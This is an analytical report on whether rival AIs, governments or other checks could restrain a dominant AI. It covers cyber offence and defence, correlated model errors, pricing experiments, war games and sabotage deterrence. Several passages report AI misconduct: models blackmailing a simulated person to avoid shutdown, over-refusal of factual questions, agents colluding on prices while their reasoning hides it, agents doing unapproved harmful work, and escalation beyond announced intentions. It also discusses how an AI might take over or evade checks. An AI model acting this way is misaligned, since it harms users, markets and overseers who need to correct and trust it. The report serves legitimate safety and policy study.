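If AI does much of the work of improving AI, a small lead could become a large one. OpenAI, which has published the most detailed figures on this, announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

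In November a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) from OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

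These figures don't mean that research is going twice as fast. Even if agents did 46% of all OpenAI's research instantly, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 54% at the old speed. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity. Spending has also grown faster than results. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling every month, whereas the success rate took seven months to double.

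Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes, and its internal measure of capability had risen steadily. The company credited an unusually good model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But in a November interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The October report is probably better evidence, because it rests on measurements rather than one executive's judgement, unless a lot changed in a few weeks.

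Even a real speed-up would widen the gaps only if it helped some developers more than others. If a leader three months ahead began working 1.85 times as fast while its competitor got no help from AI, after a year it would be ahead by 13 months of the competitor's work. If both sped up equally, the competitor could do the work that separated them in 1.6 months instead of three. So far, equal speed-ups look closer to the truth for the largest American companies, because they all have strong coding agents and sell them to the public.

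Poorer developers may have more trouble keeping up. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A laboratory with a tenth of the revenue can't give its staff the same help unless cheaper models are good enough.

The measured gaps don't yet show a clear trend. Open-weight models fell slightly further behind on Epoch's general score between October 2025 and May 2026, but British government tests found that they caught up in hacking. If AI research is starting to separate the leaders from the rest, the effect is either too recent to appear in these figures or is happening with models that outsiders can't test.

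### How investment changes the balance between attack and defence

A follower half a year behind can still protect itself if defence is easy enough. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that, in some kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest case is an invasion. If two countries each have a few hundred soldiers along a border, the attacker can gather its troops at one point and walk through a gap. If each has millions, the defender can cover the whole border and the attacker finds no gaps. Software can work in a similar way. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds a given flaw with probability q and the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker ends up with

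100 · q · (1 − q)

flaws that the defender has missed.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides' tools improve, the program becomes less safe until each side finds half of the flaws, and safer after that. The danger is therefore greatest when AI finds many flaws but also misses many. A defender can avoid some of this danger by getting the better tools first. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws while attackers still find only 10%, attackers are left with one flaw instead of nine.

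### Claude Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be so much better at hacking that it shouldn't release it to everyone. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

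Anthropic's head start was short. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which customers could use from 23 April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. In June Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A competitor could sell something similar within weeks, so Anthropic's caution could gain only a limited amount of time.

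Open-weight models are a bigger problem for defenders, because nobody can control who uses them and users can easily remove their safeguards. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as an Anthropic model from February. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimates the overall lag behind frontier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch estimated that its successor, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months.

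A lag of this size now means roughly a twofold difference in hacking ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. The best models had doubled the length of task they could manage every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also 5.7 months behind, so they could manage tasks about half as long.

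A weaker model can make up for this with more computing. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use five times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the length of the tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the usual pace of progress, that improvement would have taken ten months, which is longer than the open models' lag. A follower with plenty of chips could sometimes match a leader's attack or defence with a weaker model, as long as the leader didn't use more computing too.

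### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Defenders don't fix every flaw they find, although the table above assumes they do. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. At the average rate since April, fixing the rest would take about 13 years.

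If defenders found 90% of the flaws in a program but fixed only the same 4% of those they found, attackers who found half of all the flaws could still use about 48 of every 100. If the defenders fixed everything they found, the attackers would have five. The real situation is probably better, because people tend to fix the worst flaws first and may not record every fix. But an AI that finds more flaws doesn't help much when tired volunteers have to check and repair each one.

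Fixes can even help attackers, because many software projects publish corrected code before users receive the update, and an AI can work out the flaw from the correction. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used such corrections to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. So defenders with a better private model may still lose to attackers with a free one, if the attackers can use the defenders' discoveries before users install the fix.

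Even so, there has been no general collapse of computer security. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled, to about 1,400 in 2026. But if AI had made attack overwhelmingly easier than defence, the share should have risen too.

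Survey results are also somewhat reassuring. Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults in June and September 2026 whether they had experienced a cyber incident, and found no detectable increase in reported incidents after the release of Claude Fable 5. But three months is a short time, and people don't always know when someone has broken into their accounts. An AI preparing to take over would also try much harder than a criminal to avoid notice.

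### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders had to act almost as fast as attackers. Security researchers had used models from OpenAI and Google to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, the project released fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked beforehand, and many people feared that attackers with AI would reach unprotected websites first. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

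By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation. Defence held, at least for those first days, partly because honest researchers found the flaws first and website owners were willing to shut people out while they repaired their systems. Neither would have helped much against an attacker that had found the flaws months earlier and kept quiet.

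The episode also shows an advantage of having several suppliers. The researchers could use models from two companies, so neither could have prevented the audit by refusing access. If one company had owned the only capable AI, everyone else would have depended on its willingness to look for flaws and report them, including flaws it might want to use itself.

In the earlier timing model, a finished defence stops every attack, but real defence is never finished because people keep writing software with new flaws. A general AI might secure its own datacentre within days because it could rewrite the software there and install the fixes at once. Securing hospitals, power companies and ministries would take much longer. So a counterweight could secure itself while the people it was supposed to protect were still exposed.

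### Companies that test each other's models

Competing developers can also test each other's AI directly for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results in August in two reports called *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic did part of its testing with an automated auditor built on its own model, Claude, so one company's AI was already helping to check another's.

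Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more things up. But Anthropic also judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of its tests.

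Some faults appeared on both sides. Given a strong motive and an obvious opportunity, every model that Anthropic tested, including its own, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated person to avoid being shut down. All of them except o3 also tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily. These shared faults are evidence against the idea that rival AIs would fail independently, although the human testers still noticed them because they had designed tests to provoke them.

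The exercise was also easier than checking a dominant AI would be, because both companies had agreed to take part, they had similar skills, and the models were already on sale. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out that August, wasn't included. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although it said it would still allow safety testing. A company with the only general AI could refuse such tests, and its competitors would then have to judge the AI by what it did in the world.

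## Experiments in which several AI systems interact

Tests like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models find the faults that testers think to look for. A second AI is less likely to notice a fault that nobody had thought of if it has the same fault. Researchers have measured how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. They have also put models together in markets, war games and board games to see whether the models compete, make deals or fight.

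### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On a harder set of questions that 349 models answered, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure.

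These percentages measure how often people would get no warning when both AIs are wrong, since two different wrong answers at least reveal a problem. They don't measure how often the second AI fails when the first does. Suppose the second AI also fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, 17% of the first AI's mistakes produce no disagreement. If they match 60% of the time, 30% do. The second AI is still useful in that case, but it misses nearly twice as many mistakes.

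When a single failure would be a disaster, what matters is the chance that both AIs fail. If each fails with probability p, and r is the correlation between their failures, that chance is

p² + r · p(1 − p).

| Chance that each AI fails | Both fail, r = 0 | Both fail, r = 0.3 | Both fail, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 0.70% |

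If two AIs each have a 1% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is a hundred times smaller. If the correlation between their failures is 0.3, it is only about three times smaller. Even a modest correlation therefore removes most of the protection against rare failures, which are the ones likely to remain after developers fix the common ones.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents that ran on the same model. If r is the average correlation, n such agents are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so ten were worth about 1.4, and a million would be worth less than 1.5. A market of ten agents got 68% of its questions right, compared with 70% for one agent working alone.

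*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of the agents refused. This suggests that a large population of AIs might not restrain itself if most of them are copies of a few models.

Models from different developers can look just as similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But correlations between forecasting errors overstate how similar the models are, because some events are unpredictable. If three perfect forecasters each gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors would match exactly, even though none had made a mistake.

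Programming gives cleaner evidence, since a program either passes a test or fails it. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance could explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents that used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. They ran 48 of the programs on a million test cases, and two or more programs failed together on 429 of them. Unrelated failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contained them.

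Having several programs still helped. When three of them voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst result fell from 10,469 failures to 419. But the test cases were random, whereas an attacker would look for the inputs on which all the programs fail.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs gave 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were unrelated, and only 24% if one model had written all five. The programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, than on ordinary ones, and an attempted takeover would also be an extreme case. However, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which conflicts with what Kim and colleagues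 found, so it is still unclear whether models' failures will become more or less alike as the models improve.

A majority vote can also overrule a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, although with so many models some would be right by luck. The majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. So at least one model could nearly always have corrected the others, but people who didn't already know the law couldn't have told which one.

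*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the 2025 study, questions how to interpret such results, because models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, and half of the questions are hard. Each is wrong 30% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of the questions. The real figure is 13%, even if the models have nothing else in common. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between real models disappeared, and in some cases it reversed.

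But the only sign that a question is hard may be that many models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, this method will count the questions it affects as hard. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. Both are equally bad for someone relying on a second AI, but training that AI differently would help with a shared blind spot and might do nothing about a problem that is hard for everyone.

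Choosing a second AI that differs from the first has helped a little so far. Tieman and Markou measured how similarly 38 models wrote by checking how well their answers compressed together in one file. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, the groups picked for dissimilar writing gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of equal ability.

The studies of shared errors are good evidence about whether a second AI could find what the first had missed, but weak evidence about whether both would have bad goals. They measure mistakes, and a misaligned AI could find the right answer and hide it. Two AIs that both overlook the same back door might still have different goals, and AIs with quite different knowledge could both learn to seek power because their developers rewarded similar behaviour.

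### Whether AI sellers compete or collude

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. Each agent could see the other's past prices but couldn't send it messages. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation. In 42 runs of 300 rounds each, the agents consistently set prices above the competitive level. With one version of the instructions, their profits were close to monopoly levels.

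The agents' notes occasionally mentioned the risk of a price war. When the researchers restarted runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more. They repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. In this market, where each unit costs 1 to supply, two competing firms should charge about 1.47 and a monopoly about 1.93. GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average.

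In these experiments, both sellers used the same model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers to see what would break the collusion. Most of their agents used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
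| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The row with a larger and a smaller model is the closest to the case of a leading AI and its rival. The difference in ability hardly affected the price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. If AIs behaved like this outside a market, a slightly weaker rival could cooperate with the leader and follow its lead instead of keeping it in check. The results for four and five sellers are more encouraging for those who want many AIs, although three sellers colluded more successfully than two.

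Small choices in setting up AI agents can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high if they saw a full record of their rival's prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and revised their plans only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Testing the models or reading their instructions therefore wouldn't be enough for regulators to tell whether two AIs would compete.

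Telling the agents to compete may not be enough. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that reasoning models tended to collude regardless of their firms' instructions, and that their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal it. Early attempts to steer agents towards competition were more promising. In simulations for *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), collusion broke down when a few large firms had to follow a fixed rule of always choosing the most profitable response to the market. This suggests that one rival firmly committed to competing could disrupt collusion among the others. But such a rule is much easier to write for prices than for a struggle over power.

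Agents that can talk to each other sometimes form open cartels. The forum report *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes agents that agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the profitable trades, although nobody had suggested this. The share of games with an illegality score of 7 or more was 75% for Grok 4, 51% for o3, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Agreements between AI systems don't always last. The testing company Andon Labs runs a contest in which models from different developers manage competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other. In July 2026 the contestants were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol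 finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. The agents knew that their competitors were AIs, but not which ones.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another contest, in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to start fixing prices. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one case it planned to become a competitor's wholesaler to dictate that competitor's prices. A leading AI might try something similar with a rival that needed its software or chips.

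Models from different developers also vary in how they treat a partner that cooperates. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that cheated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result, and Anthropic's Claude adapted more to its opponent. So a deal that two models from one developer would keep might fail between models from different developers.

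Keppo and colleagues' theoretical model helps to show what might change if the AIs had lasting goals. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a round while they collude. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 once, and then 6 a round for ever in the price war that follows. If it values each round at δ times the one before, it sticks to the deal when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 5/9.

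An AI with long-term goals would have a high δ, so it should be more willing to keep such a deal than an agent whose only task is to make money this year. However, a shop that undercuts its competitor still has to face it the next day. If one surprise attack removed the rival for good and earned the attacker 15 in every later round, the deal would not be worth keeping at any value of δ. The pricing experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to AIs that have to keep dealing with each other, but not to an AI that can eliminate its rival.

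### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, also had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

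The models didn't deter each other very well. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use on a battlefield. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, however badly it was losing.

Having more weapons didn't help a model whose opponents expected it to hold back. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal but lost all four of its games against other models, which learned that they could safely escalate. In games with a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won six of eight. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, and a simulated accident turned the attack into all-out war.

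Both results bear on whether a rival could keep the leading AI in check. A rival strong enough to resist the leader may fail to restrain it if the leader doesn't believe the rival will act. And an AI that has been peaceful for years could behave differently when it is about to lose its last chance to win, for instance because a competitor's system is nearly ready.

The models' promises were also least reliable when they mattered most. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play, it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this in their records but didn't adjust. If general AIs behaved like this, a long history of keeping small agreements would be weak evidence that they would keep a treaty in a crisis.

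The outcome depended heavily on which models were playing. In the same crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening nuclear attacks on each other's homelands, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. An equal balance of power therefore wouldn't guarantee peace between AIs, because evenly matched pairs can behave very differently.

However, the games encouraged escalation. Some scenarios described a model's opportunity as one that might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for unpredictability. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, but the scenario had more or less suggested this idea. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other details. The models also lost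 nothing real when their countries lost.

Wording alone can change an AI system's answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 15.8% of its answers, and in 24.0% when the researchers added phrases about an existential threat and a high payload. Claude's rate went from 9.6% to 10.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. A government that feared a foreign superintelligence would probably describe its situation as existential, so an AI adviser that reacted like DeepSeek would make a preventive attack more likely.

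Payne's games had no human players, so we can't tell from them whether people would have done much better. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that included people. In its simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

A general AI with lasting goals would have more at stake than a model playing a president in a game. It might be more cautious, since a nuclear war could destroy the datacentres it runs on, but it might also refuse any concession that would permanently weaken it. Much of present models' behaviour seems to come from the role and story people give them, so these games are better evidence about AIs that advise governments than about AIs that pursue their own goals.

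### Whether weaker AIs would unite against a strong one

Payne's games had only two players, so nobody could form an alliance. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate, often in private, and then all move at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. A player who gets too far ahead normally has to worry that the others will unite against them.

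In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played 20 games as France against the same set of opponents. Larger models generally scored better. OpenAI's o3 typically built a large army, yet the other players stayed on good terms with it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also scored well but was much less popular. o3's good relations suggest that the other players did not reliably balance against the strongest power.

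When the researchers removed the negotiations, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could be due to chance, to 3.1. One explanation is that o3's promises to other players had limited what it could do. If so, negotiation might restrain a strong AI even if nobody forms an alliance against it. But the opponents may have been too weak to recognise the danger. The models were general chatbots that weren't specially trained for the game, and 6 to 14% of their orders contained errors.

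A better test would give one model a steadily growing lead and let the others choose whether to join it, bargain with it or unite against it. It would also need models from several developers and enough games to separate skill from luck. The Diplomacy games do suggest that balancing among AIs could fail if one AI stayed friendly with its weaker rivals and kept growing until an alliance against it could no longer win.

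## Whether something other than a rival AI could be the check

If people can't rely on weaker AIs to unite against a stronger one, they may do better with a check that doesn't need a second AI. Governments already have two possible checks, nuclear weapons and sabotage. The leader could also accept binding limits on itself, several countries could develop general AI together, or developers could agree not to build anything strong enough to dominate.

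### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons let a weak country hurt a strong one without first defeating its army. James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7% as many as the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Now it is fairly safe from invasion, although the United States has thousands more warheads and a far larger economy. Fearon concludes that the wealth and weapons a general AI might create wouldn't let its owner conquer a nuclear power either.

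Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail even while its army is losing. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects a country's survival much better than its smaller interests. A government might well risk nuclear war to avoid occupation, but would hardly do so to keep a fishing ground or a favourable trade rule. The owner of a general AI could therefore make a long series of demands, none worth a nuclear war to resist, and gain much of what conquest would have brought.

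To remove the protection altogether, an AI would have to destroy all the enemy's weapons at once or stop every one it fired. Suppose a country has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. On average two survive, and the chance that none does is only 13%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. The defender can lower the attacker's odds further with decoys. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate its chances reliably.

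Missile defence would have to be almost perfect too, and a country that feared its missiles would be stopped could deliver its bombs another way. Fearon suggests it could smuggle small ones into the enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

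The calculation above treats the 200 weapons as separate targets, but a cyberattack on the system that carries launch orders might disable all of them at once. Fearon answers that countries can disconnect these systems from the internet more thoroughly. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the system. Fearon admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who give and carry out the orders.

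Other writers are less confident. Rendall and colleagues report that several analysts worry AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence that no missile could get through. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object to Fearon's reluctance to reason about a superintelligence nobody can yet describe, because a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine. Leaders might also fire first in a crisis if they wrongly believed a disarming attack was coming.

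Fearon's case seems strongest for the first years after a general AI appears. Hunting submarines takes sensors and missiles as well as intelligence, and the other side can add decoys while the leader builds that hardware. The gorilla comparison is more convincing later, if the leader has had a decade to build things that nobody else understands.

Nuclear weapons already exist, so they can't arrive too late to check the first AI, and they don't share an AI's faults unless governments put AIs in charge of them. But they protect only the countries that have them and perhaps their allies, and they wouldn't protect citizens whose own government used the AI against them. They are also a poor threat against a misaligned AI, because it has no cities to lose and may have copies in the country that would have to launch them. Fearon takes no position on AIs that act for themselves.

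### Threats of sabotage

A government could also try to stop a rival from finishing a dominant AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect it to develop without a treaty, because datacentres are easy to damage and no great power would let another build something that threatened its survival.

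Under MAIM, each state spies on the other's AI projects. If one bids for dominance, the other starts with cyberattacks, then disrupts chip supplies or sabotages equipment, and may finally fire conventional missiles at datacentres and their power plants. Knowing this, neither makes the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would strengthen the arrangement by having both states deliberately keep their datacentres vulnerable, perhaps with jointly controlled off-switches.

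Sabotage would take far fewer resources than building a counterweight AI, because a follower can wreck a datacentre without being able to match the model inside it. It could also stop an AI whether it was misaligned or obedient. But the MAIM proposal drew criticism within weeks. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined what changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Much of the dispute is about detection, red lines and escalation.

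An invented example shows why detection matters. Suppose a government regularly reviews a rival's AI projects, and in 5% of reviews the rival really is close to building a dominant AI. The government's spies recognise the danger in 80% of those cases, but they also raise the alarm in 10% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 reviews, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If the government attacked at every alarm, about 70% of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

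The most obvious red line is recursive self-improvement, but it happens gradually. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them, and no percentage would mark the start of a bid for dominance. An early line would forbid work that the large AI companies do every day, while a late one might leave only weeks to act. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a precise line lets an opponent work out how far it can safely go. A vaguer threat might keep it further away.

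Escalation is dangerous because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless. They think a government might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But by then there might be little time for the gentler steps.

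Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that a state losing the race might willingly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent. According to May 2025 figures, the United States had five times as much computing power in large AI clusters as China, so it would have lost five times as much if each had destroyed all the other's clusters. MAIM therefore restrains the leader more than the follower. Supporters of a counterweight might welcome that, but the imbalance also gives the follower a reason to attack a leader that isn't trying to dominate anyone.

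The follower might also prefer not to attack. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let the Americans reach general AI first, then steal the results themselves and put them to use faster. Sabotage would destroy what they hoped to copy. If the leading country suspected this, it would have less reason to fear MAIM, and it might spend more on protecting its secrets than its power supply.

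Keeping datacentres vulnerable could make it easier for people to shut down a misaligned AI, even if nobody attacks the datacentres. But terrorists and criminals could use the same weaknesses that a responsible government would.

### Promises by the leader

Other states have less reason to attack the leading state if they believe it won't abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if it had an AI that made such a threat easy. The paper calls this kind of threat "trampling".

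How convincing the promise must be depends on what the adversary already believes. Suppose a country would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 15 if it fought a preventive war now. It thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 40% chance that an American government would use it to trample the country. The chance of all three is 10%, so the expected loss from waiting is 10, and the country waits. If it becomes certain of the first two, the expected loss rises to 40. To prevent war, American promises would then have to lower its estimate of the chance of being trampled from 40% to below 15%.

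This is consistent with Patell and Guest's conclusion that restraint is hard to prove when everyone is sure the leader will get overwhelming power, but easier to prove under realistic uncertainty. The promise also may not have to last forever, because the adversary may expect to catch up eventually.

A leader can make a promise more believable by arranging a penalty for breaking it, which political scientists call tying hands. A president might declare publicly that American AI will never undermine another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But this stops only a leader who values domination less than the reputation that would be lost. A leader who values domination more can make the same promise and break it once the AI is built. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary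 if the United States seemed to gain.

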